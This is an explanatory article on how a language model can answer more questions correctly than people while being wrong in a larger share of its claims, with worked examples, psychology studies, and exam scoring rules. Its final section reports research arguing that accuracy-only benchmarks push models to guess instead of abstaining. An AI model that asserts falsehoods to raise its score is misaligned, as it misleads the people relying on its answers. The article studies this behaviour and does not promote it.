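# Breadth of knowledge versus per-claim reliability in comparing language models with humans

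## Knowing many facts and rarely asserting falsehoods are different things

Breadth of knowledge is the share of a set of questions that a person or language model can answer correctly. Per-claim reliability is the share of their claims that are true. A model can answer more questions correctly than any person and still be wrong in a larger share of its claims than a specialist who says "I don't know" when unsure.

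Suppose Paul and Nora take a 100-question quiz. Paul answers every question and gets 70 right. Nora answers only the 60 questions she feels sure about, gets 57 right, and says "I don't know" to the other 40. Paul gives more right answers, but someone who hears one answer from each and can't check them has better reason to believe Nora, because 3 of her 60 answers are false, compared with 30 of his 100.

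### Three counts and four measures

Each response in such a quiz is correct, wrong or declined (usually called an abstention). The basic measures are all calculated from the number of each.

| Measure | Calculation | Paul | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / declined | counts | 70 / 30 / 0 | 57 / 3 / 40 |
| Coverage | (correct + wrong) ÷ all questions | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 70% | 57% |
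| Per-claim accuracy | correct ÷ (correct + wrong) | 70% | 95% |
| Per-claim error | wrong ÷ (correct + wrong) | 30% | 5% |

Accuracy treats an abstention exactly like an error, since neither adds to the correct answers. Per-claim accuracy, which machine-learning papers also call precision or selective accuracy, leaves abstentions out of the count. A simple identity connects the two:

accuracy = coverage × per-claim accuracy

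It holds because the number of answers given appears once on top and once underneath, and cancels. For Nora, 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57.

The same accuracy score is therefore compatible with many levels of reliability. Of 100 questions, a contestant with Nora's 57% might have answered all of them and got 43 wrong, answered 75 and got 76% of those right, or answered 57 and made no mistakes. Accuracy is only a lower bound on per-claim accuracy, so it is least informative on hard questions, where scores are low. At 95% accuracy the distinction hardly matters, but from a score of 30% a listener learns almost nothing about whether to believe a given answer.

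Nora's 95% covers only the 60 questions she chose to answer. Suppose the quizmaster makes her guess at the 40 she declined and she gets 13 right. She now has 70 correct and 30 wrong, the same as Paul. Then the two contestants know equally much, and the whole difference in the table comes from the answers Nora withheld. It also matters which answers she withheld. If she had dropped 40 at random, she would have had about 42 correct out of 60, still 70%, and would have lost 28 correct answers without improving her accuracy. Her policy works only because how sure she feels roughly tracks whether she is right. This match between how sure someone is and how often they are right is called calibration.

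A contestant who declines every question makes no errors but gives no information, and their per-claim accuracy is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Neither the error count nor per-claim accuracy is therefore enough on its own. How many right answers are worth giving up to avoid one wrong answer depends on the stakes, and a test can set this trade-off by deducting points for errors.

### Power and reliability

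Philosophers made this distinction long before language models existed. William James observed in the 1890s that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims, and Alvin Goldman built the distinction into a theory of knowledge in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986). Goldman evaluated belief-forming processes, such as perception, memory and inference, on more than one scale. A process is reliable if a large share of the beliefs it produces are true, and powerful if it can correctly answer a large share of the questions a person wants to settle. He discussed reliability alongside justification, and power in a separate chapter with problem solving and speed.

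Someone who forms a belief only under ideal conditions may almost never be wrong, yet know almost nothing. Someone who forms a belief about every question that comes up will hold more true beliefs, along with many false ones. In the quiz, Paul showed more power and Nora more reliability.

Goldman, a reliabilist, held that whether a person is entitled to a belief depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* defines a reliable process as one that produces mostly true beliefs, or a high ratio of true to false ones, which leaves open how high the ratio must be. Alston's *Goldman on Epistemic Justification* recounts that Goldman considered setting the standard at what humans commonly attain, or at the best they could attain, before tentatively choosing an absolute standard of more than half true. Alston objected to any single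 minimum. People expect far fewer errors in what someone sees in good light, directly in front of them, than in what the same person remembers from early life, so a memory can be justified at a lower rate of truth than eyesight would need. The objection also applies to per-claim error, since a 5% error rate may be excellent for guesses about a colleague's motives and terrible for reading a clock.

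Alston also agreed with Goldman that a process's reliability can differ from its track record. Reliability is the share of truths the process would yield over a long and varied run of cases. A bad instrument used once may happen to give a correct reading, and a good instrument that has never been used has no track record at all. Nora's score of 57 out of 60 is therefore stronger evidence about her reliability on questions like those in the quiz than on other questions. The same is true of a score on any benchmark, which is AI researchers' term for a standard test set.

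### What people do when they may withhold an answer

Psychologists have studied this distinction in experiments. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, separated the quantity of memory from its accuracy, a distinction for which Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) cite work as early as 1904. Their "quantity" is the share of all the items to be remembered that people answer correctly, which AI benchmarks call accuracy. Their "accuracy" is the share of given answers that are correct, which is per-claim accuracy.

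In their example, five people were present at an event, and a witness names three of them, all correctly. Memory quantity is 60%, because she named three of the five, and per-claim accuracy is 100%. If she also names someone who was not there, quantity stays at 60% but per-claim accuracy drops to 75%. Omissions lower the quantity score, while per-claim accuracy depends only on what she says. The two scores can differ only if the witness is free to keep silent; when an experimenter demands an answer to every item, they are the same.

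Koriat and Goldsmith used this distinction to resolve a puzzle in memory research. Specialists in eyewitness testimony trusted free recall, in which witnesses produce their own account, over recognition and directed questions. But laboratory studies of word lists had long found that people do better at recognition, where they choose among given options. The eyewitness specialists were measuring how trustworthy people's reports were, while the laboratory studies measured how much people recovered. It was also easy to overlook that people may leave things out in free recall but must answer every item in a standard recognition test.

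In three laboratory experiments first published in 1994, the two psychologists varied these features independently. Some participants recalled answers and others recognized them, and within each format some had to answer every question while others could skip. Recognition produced more correct answers because of its format. Recall's higher per-claim accuracy, however, came entirely from being allowed to skip questions. When both groups could skip, their per-claim accuracy was virtually identical. The advantage of free over forced reporting ranged from 61% to 89% for recall and from 15% to 38% for recognition.

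Koriat and Goldsmith also varied the money at stake. Under a moderate incentive, participants lost as much for a wrong answer as they earned for a right one. Under a severe incentive, they earned a bonus for each right answer but lost all their winnings if they volunteered a single wrong one. Participants under the severe incentive gave fewer correct answers but substantially improved their per-claim accuracy, and a quarter of them made no errors. Most earlier studies that Koriat and Goldsmith review found that paying people to remember more items did not increase the number they got right, and pressing them to report more mostly added errors.

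People can decide to assert fewer falsehoods, at least where they have some sense of which answers are shaky, but they cannot decide to know more. Koriat and Goldsmith split answering into monitoring, in which a person judges how likely a candidate answer is to be right, and control, in which the person decides whether to give it, considering the consequences of an error. Their experiments and simulations indicate that the gain in per-claim accuracy, and the loss in quantity that generally comes with it, depend critically on both the incentive to be accurate and the quality of the monitoring. A human expert's low error rate may come as much from this screening as from what the expert knows.

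Speakers can avoid error by being vague as well as by staying silent. A person who is unsure whether a treaty dates from 1994 or 1996 can say "the mid-1990s". Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) studied this choice of how precise to be in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, and Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) describe accuracy and informativeness as generally competing goals. The three-way count scores "the mid-1990s" as correct although it conveys less than "1994", so a speaker can raise per-claim accuracy by making claims that are hard to get wrong. The count therefore needs a separate check on how much an answer conveys.

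### Truthfulness as a standard for AI

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) brought the distinction into the discussion of what to require of AI systems. The leading language model at the time was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They credited such systems with a "remarkable breadth of shallow knowledge" but judged them much worse than thoughtful humans at being truthful.

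Evans and colleagues distinguished a broad sense of truthfulness from a narrow one. A broadly truthful system would avoid misleading people with true statements, be clear and informative, and be well calibrated and open about the limits of its knowledge. They thought this standard was too vague to enforce. The narrow sense requires only that a system avoid stating falsehoods, and the system almost always has the option of staying silent. Formally, a system is truthful if, for every statement S, its stating S implies that S is true. This condition places no demand on questions the system declines to answer, so a system that never states anything satisfies it trivially.

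Evans and colleagues recognized this and argued that developers should raise both the probability that whatever a system states is true and the probability that it will state any given truth when asked. They compare these aims to soundness and completeness in logic. A sound system proves only truths, which corresponds to 100% per-claim accuracy, and a complete system proves all truths, which corresponds to the limit of breadth.

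Evans and colleagues propose a standard weaker than the definition, because no real system is perfectly sound and nobody has a full list of truths to check against. Their standard forbids "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where an AI system could feasibly have recognized this. What counts as unacceptable varies with the setting. A statement more than 50% likely to be true may still fail if the system delivers it with far more confidence than it deserves, so a bar like Goldman's would be too low in some contexts. A false claim is not necessarily a lie, which they define as a falsehood strategically selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no regard for truth.

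*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests truthfulness in the narrow sense of not asserting falsehoods. Its 817 questions, written to draw out popular misconceptions, cover 38 categories, including health, law and finance. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Human graders, who did not know which model had produced an answer, scored each answer separately for truth and informativeness. "I have no comment" gets full marks for truth but almost none for informativeness if the question has an answer. The reply "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless, is scored the same way. Lin and colleagues note that a model could be perfectly truthful by answering "No comment" every time. They loosely compare truthfulness to precision and informativeness to recall, which is the share of everything there was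 to find that a search finds.

GPT-3's results on TruthfulQA show why answers need to be scored for informativeness as well as truth. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the largest version answered 20% of the questions truthfully, and 18% both truthfully and informatively. A "helpful" prompt then told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. True answers rose to 58%, the best result of any model tested, but answers that were both true and informative rose only to 21%. Nearly all of the gain came from true answers that gave no information. Still, the share of informative answers that were true rose from about 19% to about 34%, which means the model was withholding false answers more often than true ones. The smallest model in another family, UnifiedQA, matched GPT-3's 58% for truth, but only 8% of its answers were both true and informative.

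Lin and colleagues recruited one outside researcher for comparison, who answered 250 of the questions, chosen at random, with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. Of this person's answers, 94% were true and 87% were both true and informative. Six percent were false, while GPT-3 with the helpful prompt gave false and informative answers 42% of the time. Among informative answers, about 94% of the human's were true, compared with about 34% of GPT-3's. Lin and colleagues suspected that a third of the participant's errors were disagreements with their answer key and that the rest came from haste.

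The scores of 94% for one human participant and 58% for GPT-3 date from 2021, and even then the comparison favored the human. The participant could look things up, while GPT-3 answered from memory. Lin and colleagues had also tested many of their draft questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right; 437 of the final 817 questions came through that filter.

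## How a model can outscore every person and still err more often per claim

A model can outscore every person on a test that spans many fields because no one is an expert in all of them. It can still err more often per claim, as an example with invented numbers shows.

### Ten fields and ten specialists

A test has 1,000 questions, 100 in each of ten fields such as law, medicine and history. A model answers every question and gets 700 right. Ten specialists, one from each field, take the same test and may decline questions. Each of them answers 90 questions in her own field and gets 88 right. In each of the nine other fields she answers only the 10 questions she feels sure about and gets 9 right. That gives her 88 + 81 = 169 right answers and 2 + 9 = 11 wrong ones, and she declines the other 820.

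The model has more than four times her score, and it beats the other nine specialists by the same margin. But 30% of its claims are false, compared with 6% of hers.

If the ten specialists work as a panel, with each question going only to the expert in its field, the panel gives 880 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

| Invented example | Right / wrong / declined | Coverage | Accuracy | Per-claim error |
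|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 700 / 300 / 0 | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| One specialist | 169 / 11 / 820 | 18% | 16.9% | 6.1% |
| Panel of ten | 880 / 20 / 100 | 90% | 88% | 2.2% |

The model beats every individual on accuracy but loses to the panel on both measures, even though no specialist knows more on the panel than she did alone. Pooling raises coverage from 18% to 90% because every question now reaches someone who has studied the subject. It also lowers the error rate because the specialists no longer answer questions outside their own fields, where one in ten of their answers was wrong. The calculation assumes that someone sends each question to the right expert. Whether a panel is a fair baseline for a single model is a separate question.

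Researchers sometimes pool people's answers only because each person has answered too few questions. *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) compared about 70 AI systems with 155 players of Quizbowl, a trivia game whose clues get easier as a question goes on. Most players had tried only a few dozen questions, and just five had answered more than 1,500, so the researchers combined players into groups of 5, 10 or 15. They chose the groups to cover as many questions as possible and took a majority vote when several members had answered the same one. They grouped players by similar skill, not by subject, so each group covered more questions than a single player but didn't divide the subjects among specialists as a panel would.

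### More right answers in the specialist's own field

In the ten-field example, the model outscores each specialist because of the nine fields she hasn't studied. But a model can also outscore a specialist in her own field and still err more often per claim. Suppose a stronger model answers all 100 questions in that field and gets 92 right and 8 wrong, while the specialist again gets 88 right and 2 wrong and declines 10. The model gives more right answers, but 8% of its claims are wrong, compared with about 2% of hers. An answer from the model is therefore between three and four times as likely to be wrong as one from her.

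The model gives four more right answers and six more wrong answers than she does. Whether that is better overall depends on how heavily the scoring penalizes wrong answers.

### The coverage condition

The identity from the quiz, accuracy = coverage × per-claim accuracy, shows exactly when this happens. The model has the higher accuracy when its coverage times its per-claim accuracy is greater than the person's coverage times hers. Dividing both sides by the person's coverage and by the model's per-claim accuracy gives the condition:

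model's coverage ÷ person's coverage > person's per-claim accuracy ÷ model's per-claim accuracy

If the person is more reliable per claim, the right-hand side is greater than 1. The model still outscores her if the ratio of its coverage to hers is larger than the ratio of her per-claim accuracy to the model's. In the one-field example, the model's coverage is 1.11 times the specialist's and her per-claim accuracy is 1.06 times the model's, so the model scores higher. The first model also has 1.11 times the panel's coverage, but the panel's per-claim accuracy is 1.40 times the model's, so the model scores lower.

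If a model answers every question, its accuracy and per-claim accuracy are equal. It outscores a person but is less reliable per claim whenever that shared figure lies between the person's accuracy and per-claim accuracy. For the specialist on the ten-field test, that range is 17% to 94%, so a model could give 800 wrong answers out of 1,000 and still outscore her. In her own field, the range is only 88% to 98%, because she declines few questions there.

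This pattern appeared before large language models, on the American television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where contestants lose money for wrong answers and so have a reason to stay silent when unsure. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) described the system IBM built to play the game and analyzed nearly 2,000 past games to measure how well the human winners played. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered on average 62% of the clues and got 92% of those right, or about 57% of all clues. By 2010 Watson was attempting 70% of test clues and getting about 85% of those right, or about 60% of all clues. Watson therefore answered a slightly larger share of all clues correctly than Jennings did, but its per-claim error rate was nearly twice his, 15% against 8%.

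Watson's lead in accuracy is doubtful because Jennings could answer only when he buzzed in before two opponents, while IBM's figures for Watson left out competition for the buzz. If he got his usual 92% of answers right, Jennings would have matched Watson by answering 65% of the clues, and he may well have known that many.

In Watson's earlier results, the condition held against typical winners but not against Jennings. At the end of 2008, the system attempted 70% of clues and got about 70% of those right, which is 49% of all clues and less than Jennings managed. Typical winners attempted 40% to 50% of clues and got 85% to 95% of those right, or about 40% of all clues at the middle of those ranges. Watson was already giving more right answers than a typical winner, but its error rate per answer was about three times as high.

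Recent language models differ from one another in the same way. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, half of which had no correct option and should have been declined. ChatGPT Astra declined 69% of the questions and got 46% of its answers wrong. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol declined about 1% and got 71% of its answers wrong. Sol still picked the correct option on about 29% of all questions, compared with about 17% for Astra, because it answered far more of them. Astra's caution also led it to decline 63% of the questions that did have a correct option.

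| Comparison (A against B) | A's coverage ÷ B's | B's per-claim accuracy ÷ A's | Higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model against one specialist, ten fields (invented) | 5.56 | 1.34 | Model |
| Model against panel (invented) | 1.11 | 1.40 | Panel |
| Stronger model against specialist, one field (invented) | 1.11 | 1.06 | Model |
| Watson in 2010 against Jennings | 1.13 | 1.08 | Watson |
| Watson in 2008 against Jennings | 1.13 | 1.31 | Jennings |
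| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol against ChatGPT Astra | 3.15 | 1.86 | Sol |

### People choose the questions they answer

The specialist's 6% error rate covers only the 180 questions she chose to answer, and she chose the ones that were easier for her. The model's 30% error rate covers all 1,000 questions.

Koriat and Goldsmith measured the size of this effect by giving students at the University of Haifa the same 60-question general-knowledge test twice, first requiring an answer to every question and then letting them skip. Students who had to produce answers from memory got 47% right when they could not skip. When they could skip, 76% of the answers they gave were right among those who stood to lose as much for an error as they gained for a right answer, and 88% among those who stood to lose ten times as much. Both groups answered only about 38% of all questions correctly. The students' knowledge had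 not changed between rounds. Their per-claim accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points because they withheld about half of their answers, of which only about one in six would have been right.

If the specialist in the one-field example resembled these students, she would get one or two of her ten declined questions right when forced to answer, bringing her to about 90, just short of the model's 92. If she got five right, she would know more than the model, despite her lower accuracy on the test.

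Exam designers met the same problem when they let candidates choose which questions to answer. Candidates who pick different questions have in effect sat different exams, and their marks can be compared only after correcting for the difference in difficulty. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993) pointed out in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams* that this correction requires knowing how well people would have done on the questions they avoided. They had examinees choose among multiple-choice questions and then answer all of them, and concluded that an exam that offers choice is fair only when the choice is unnecessary.

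The same three researchers ran an experiment of this kind with 225 students, as Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018) recount in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*. In one pair of questions, 20% of the students preferred the much harder question, but they did far better on the easy one. The students who preferred the easy question outscored them on both, so choosing well went along with knowing more. Liu and Wang, in *An empirical analysis of choice effects in examinee-selected items*, found a similar link among 513 students aged about 14, who previewed pairs of mathematics questions, stated a preference and then answered both. Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, concluded that choice does not bring out examinees' best performance.

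Letting people choose which questions to answer also distorts estimates of how hard the questions are. Pena and colleagues describe a simulation by Bradlow and Thomas with 5,000 examinees and 200 questions, 150 of them offered in pairs. When the simulated examinees could tell which questions they were likely to get right, a standard statistical model underestimated the difficulty of the questions, most severely for those in the pairs. A benchmark that lets people skip questions and infers difficulty from their answers may also underestimate it, because a question that only experts attempt can look easy.

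This selection is a bias if the comparison is meant to measure how much the specialist knows, since her 94% per-claim accuracy is little evidence of how she would have done on the 820 questions she declined. But it belongs in a comparison meant to show whether to believe her when she does answer, because she screens her answers in ordinary life too.

### Test writers choose the mix of fields

The ten-field test gives each field 100 questions, and the specialist's score depends heavily on the share that come from her field. She answers 88% of the questions in her own field correctly and 9% of those elsewhere. If the first model gets 70% right in every field, she is more accurate than the model only when her field supplies more than about 77% of the questions. If the test covered 100 fields equally instead of ten, her field would supply only 1% of the questions. Her accuracy would fall to just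 under 10%, and the model's score would rise from about four times hers to about seven times, even though neither one's accuracy within any field had changed.

Her per-claim error also depends on the mix of fields. It is 2% on a test of her field alone, 6% with ten fields and 9% with 100, because a growing share of her answers lie outside her expertise, where she errs on 10% of her claims. A model that errs on 8% of its claims in those outside fields would beat her on both measures, but in her own field the same error rate would be four times hers.

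No mix of questions is neutral. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions in six domains, which they chose partly because those domains account for 44% of US wages. They also tried the questions on leading models to make sure the final set was hard enough, which lowers models' scores without necessarily lowering people's. Their main index is the share of questions a model gets right minus the share it gets wrong. At launch in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led overall and in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital and a law firm would therefore have chosen different models from the same results. A smaller xAI model, Grok 4 Fast, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science,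 engineering and mathematics.

Reweighting can also change which model comes first in a large ranking without changing most of the order. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking of 4,576 models by their combined score on six benchmarks. When the weights were drawn at random, a different model took first place in 38% of trials, and 23 models reached the top at least once. The leader under equal weights was 441st on the mathematics benchmark. It fell to fourth when one largely redundant benchmark was removed, although the full ranking hardly changed. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) varied the subjects within a test by repeatedly assembling sets of 1,000 questions in four different ways. Changing the subjects shifted scores and reversed the order of some pairs of models.

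The comparison between people and models also depends on the type of question. Of the systems Gor and colleagues tested in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B did better than the quiz players on questions that called for a specific fact about an event or a place, but the players did better on indirect clues that required an intuitive leap. A quiz writer could therefore have favored either side by rephrasing the clues. Both models are now old, and the pattern may not hold for their successors.

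### Equal coverage and shared questions

Having both sides answer the same number of questions would make the comparison fairer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that the usual abstention scores can describe a single policy for when to answer but cannot fairly compare policies with different coverage. It therefore adjusts one method's confidence threshold until its coverage matches the other's, then compares their per-claim error.

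In the one-field example, equal coverage means having the model decline its 10 weakest answers. If 6 of those were wrong, the model would have 88 right and 2 wrong, the same as the specialist. Dropping 10 answers at random would leave its error rate at about 8%. Equal coverage removes the advantage the specialist gets from answering fewer questions, and leaves differences in knowledge and in the ability to spot one's own weak answers.

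Matching the number of answers does not ensure that the two sides answer the same questions. On the ten-field test, a model limited to 180 answers might choose the easiest questions in every field, while half of the specialist's answers come from the full range of difficulty in her own field. The model could then have the lower error rate without being better on any question they both answer.

Comparing only the questions both sides answered removes that difference. Suppose the first model gets 150 of the specialist's 180 questions right. Its error rate on them is 17%, well below its overall 30%, because questions she feels sure about tend to be easier for the model too. Her rate is 6%, so she remains the better source when the two disagree. But the comparison favors her because it covers only questions she felt sure about. It also leaves out the 820 she declined, of which the model got 550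 right and 270 wrong.

A test can instead require both sides to answer every question. The results then no longer depend on how many questions each side chooses to answer or which ones, and neither side gets credit for knowing when not to answer. On such a test, the Haifa students appear to be wrong more than half the time. All these comparisons still depend on the mix of fields the test writer chose, and they favor vague answers unless the graders check how specific each answer is.

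### When the model wins on both measures

Higher accuracy can go with more errors per claim, but it doesn't have to. A model that answers all 1,000 questions is less accurate than the panel if it gets fewer than 880 right. With 881 to 977 right, it outscores the panel but errs more often per claim. With 978 or more, it does better on both measures, because 22 errors in 1,000 claims is a slightly lower rate than the panel's 20 in 900. The model needs only 939 right answers to beat one specialist on both measures across all the questions, but it needs 98 out of 100 to beat her in her own field. A model that can decline to give its weakest answers may need fewer right answers.

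The invented specialist is also unusually careful, since she is wrong only once in ten answers even outside her field. People in general are much less careful. In *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, participants could say that they did not know or did not remember. On average they answered 33% of the questions correctly and 20% wrongly, so about 38% of the answers they gave were false. A model that answered every question and got 70% right would give more correct answers than they did, and a smaller share of its answers, 30%, would be false.

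## Scoring rules that penalize wrong answers and allow abstention

Multiple-choice exams for people mostly use one of two scoring rules. Number-right scoring gives a point for each correct answer and ignores wrong ones, so it ranks candidates by accuracy. Formula scoring also deducts points for errors. If every question has k options, and a candidate gets R questions right and W wrong, the usual formula is:

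score = R − W/(k − 1)

The deduction for wrong answers cancels what blind guessing earns on average. On questions with four options, a blind guesser averages one right answer for every three wrong. The right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses a third of a point, so the guesser averages zero, the same as leaving the questions blank. On true-false questions the deduction is a full point, so the score is the number right minus the number wrong, as *The don't know option in progress testing* explains.

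*The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades* gives two reasons for deducting marks for wrong answers. The deduction should keep lucky guesses from adding noise to the scores and encourage students to recognize what they don't know, which matters for future doctors. Without it, students usually answer nearly all the questions. According to *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, medical schools in the Netherlands, Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom have used formula scoring in progress tests. These tests are set at final-year level but taken by students in every year, so nobody expects a beginner to know most of the answers.

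### What examinees do when errors cost points

Formula scoring removes the gain from blind guessing, but few guesses are completely blind. A candidate who can rule out one of four options has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. With a penalty of 1/3 of a point for a wrong answer, guessing earns an average of 1/3 of a point and loses 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, for a net gain of 1/9. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, showed that a rational candidate who wants the highest expected score never does worse by answering than by omitting. Yet the instructions for formula-scored exams typically discourage guessing, and candidates who follow them give up points.

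Some candidates give up points by abstaining. In the Dutch medical progress test, researchers asked students who had chosen "don't know" to mark the answer they thought most likely. *The progress test of medicine* reports that students got a lower percentage of questions right under formula scoring, which suggests that they had partial knowledge they didn't use. More cautious students are especially likely to skip questions they partly know, so two students with the same knowledge can get different scores. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* lists this as a reason for number-right scoring, at least when an exam is meant to measure everything a student knows, not only what the student is confident enough to use.

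Budescu and Bar-Hillel endorsed number-right scoring because it discourages omissions and gives less weight to candidates' motives and to how well they judge their own uncertainty. In *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004) called formula scoring "irrational" and said that professionals kept using it although a better practice was available.

The SAT, a US college entrance exam, dropped its penalty for wrong answers on similar grounds. The College Board (2014), which runs the exam, announced that starting in spring 2016 a "simpler, more transparent model" would give points only for correct answers, and it encouraged students to answer every question. Education Week (2014) reported that the change was meant to take some of the strategy out of the test.

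The Dutch educators kept the "don't know" option even though it can disadvantage cautious students, because they wanted students to learn that they cannot know everything. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether formula scoring makes test scores more or less consistent.

The argument for number-right scoring depends largely on the aim of measuring knowledge alone, so it doesn't directly apply to tests of how far to trust a language model's claims.

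### The confidence threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A test-taker whose answer has probability p of being right expects to score p − L(1 − p) by giving it. This is more than zero only if:

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold t. Solving for L gives the penalty that produces a given threshold, L = t/(1 − t).

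| Wrong-answer penalty (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | Where this penalty applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Number-right scoring, accuracy |
| 1/3 | 25% | Formula scoring with four options |
| 1 | 50% | Net score; true-false exams with formula scoring |
| 3 | 75% | |
| 9 | 90% | |

Formula scoring sets the threshold for answering at 1/k, the chance of a lucky guess, so a rational candidate never gains by omitting an answer. This is a very low standard for an assertion, since it rewards answers that are only 30% likely to be right. The Haifa students in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment faced a penalty of at least 1 for each wrong answer, so they were wise to withhold the answers they did, of which only about one in six would have been right.

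The threshold also applies to a whole test. The total score, R − L × W, is positive only if per-claim accuracy is above L/(1 + L). A test-taker below that level would have scored higher by declining every question.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) suggested this kind of scoring for SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, a model needs to get more than 90% of its attempted answers right to score above zero. None of the eight models tested did, and the best, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 47% right.

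Wei and colleagues also reported an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and per-claim accuracy, which doesn't require choosing a penalty. Adam Kalai of OpenAI pointed out to them that this score can still reward guessing. For N questions, A attempted answers and R correct answers, the F-score is 2R/(N + A). Attempting one more question raises it, on average, if the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. The score therefore penalizes wrong answers only mildly, and least for the weakest models. A model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess with a better than 20% chance of being right, and even for a model with a near-perfect score, the threshold is no higher than 50%.

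A test can also award points for abstaining instead of deducting them for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, then answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining when p is greater than t, which is the same threshold as before. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this scale into the penalty scale, where a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1 − t), which is −L.

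In the 100-question quiz, Paul (70 right, 30 wrong) scores 40 and Nora (57 right, 3 wrong, 40 declined) scores 54 if each wrong answer loses a point. If wrong answers lose nothing and each abstention earns half a point, they score 70 and 77. Nora wins under both rules, and doubling the second pair of scores and subtracting 100 gives the first pair.

Some tests for people also reward abstention. *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2021) studied gender differences in willingness to guess, using about 10,000 multiple-choice math tests. Omitted answers earned a reward on half of the questions and scored the same as wrong answers on the other half.

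### The penalty at which two test-takers tie

When one test-taker has more right answers and also more wrong ones, the penalty decides who wins. Setting their scores equal and solving for L gives the penalty at which they tie:

L = difference in right answers ÷ difference in wrong answers

Below this penalty the test-taker who gave more right answers wins, and above it the more careful one does.

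| Comparison | More right answers | More wrong answers | Penalty at a tie | Threshold at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul against Nora | 13 | 27 | 0.48 | 33% |
| Model against one specialist, ten fields | 531 | 289 | 1.84 | 65% |
| Stronger model against specialist, one field | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 40% |

In the ten-field example, the model beats the specialist by 400 points to 158 with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3, the model loses, scoring −200 to the specialist's 136. In the one-field example, the specialist leads by 86 to 84 with a penalty of 1. The panel of ten specialists has more right answers than the model and fewer wrong ones, so it wins whatever the penalty.

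The threshold at which two test-takers' scores tie equals the share of the additional answers that are right. Paul gave 40 more answers than Nora and got 13 more right, or 33%. Those extra answers help someone who would act on a claim with a 33% chance of being true, but harm someone who needs better odds. When two test-takers answered different questions, this percentage describes only the net difference between them.

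### Why models guess when developers grade them on accuracy

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep asserting falsehoods partly because the usual tests reward it. In April 2026, *Nature* published their revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which added a new experiment. The four researchers worked at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology.

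Their argument about scoring covers the case L = 0, where a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Abstaining always earns 0, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score whatever the test-taker believes. For example, someone guessing a stranger's birthday at random has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If two models know the same facts, but one guesses whenever it is unsure and the other abstains, the one that guesses will score higher on accuracy.

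OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini (24% against 22%), but it answered 75% of all questions wrongly, compared with 26% for GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues later ran both models again and got lower accuracy for each.

| Test run | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Per-claim error |
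|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2026 | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |

OpenAI's "error rate" is the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly, and by that measure GPT-5-mini made about a third as many errors as o4-mini. Most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. Per-claim error, the share of a model's answers that were wrong, fell much less, from 76% for o4-mini to 54% for GPT-5-mini.

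Even so, a tiny penalty for wrong answers is enough to put GPT-5-mini first. In the 2026 run, o4-mini's share of right answers was 4.6 percentage points higher and its share of wrong answers was 56 percentage points higher, so the two models tie at a penalty of 0.08 and GPT-5-mini leads at any larger one. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini scores about −0.05 per question and o4-mini about −0.56, both below the 0 that a model would score by abstaining on every question.

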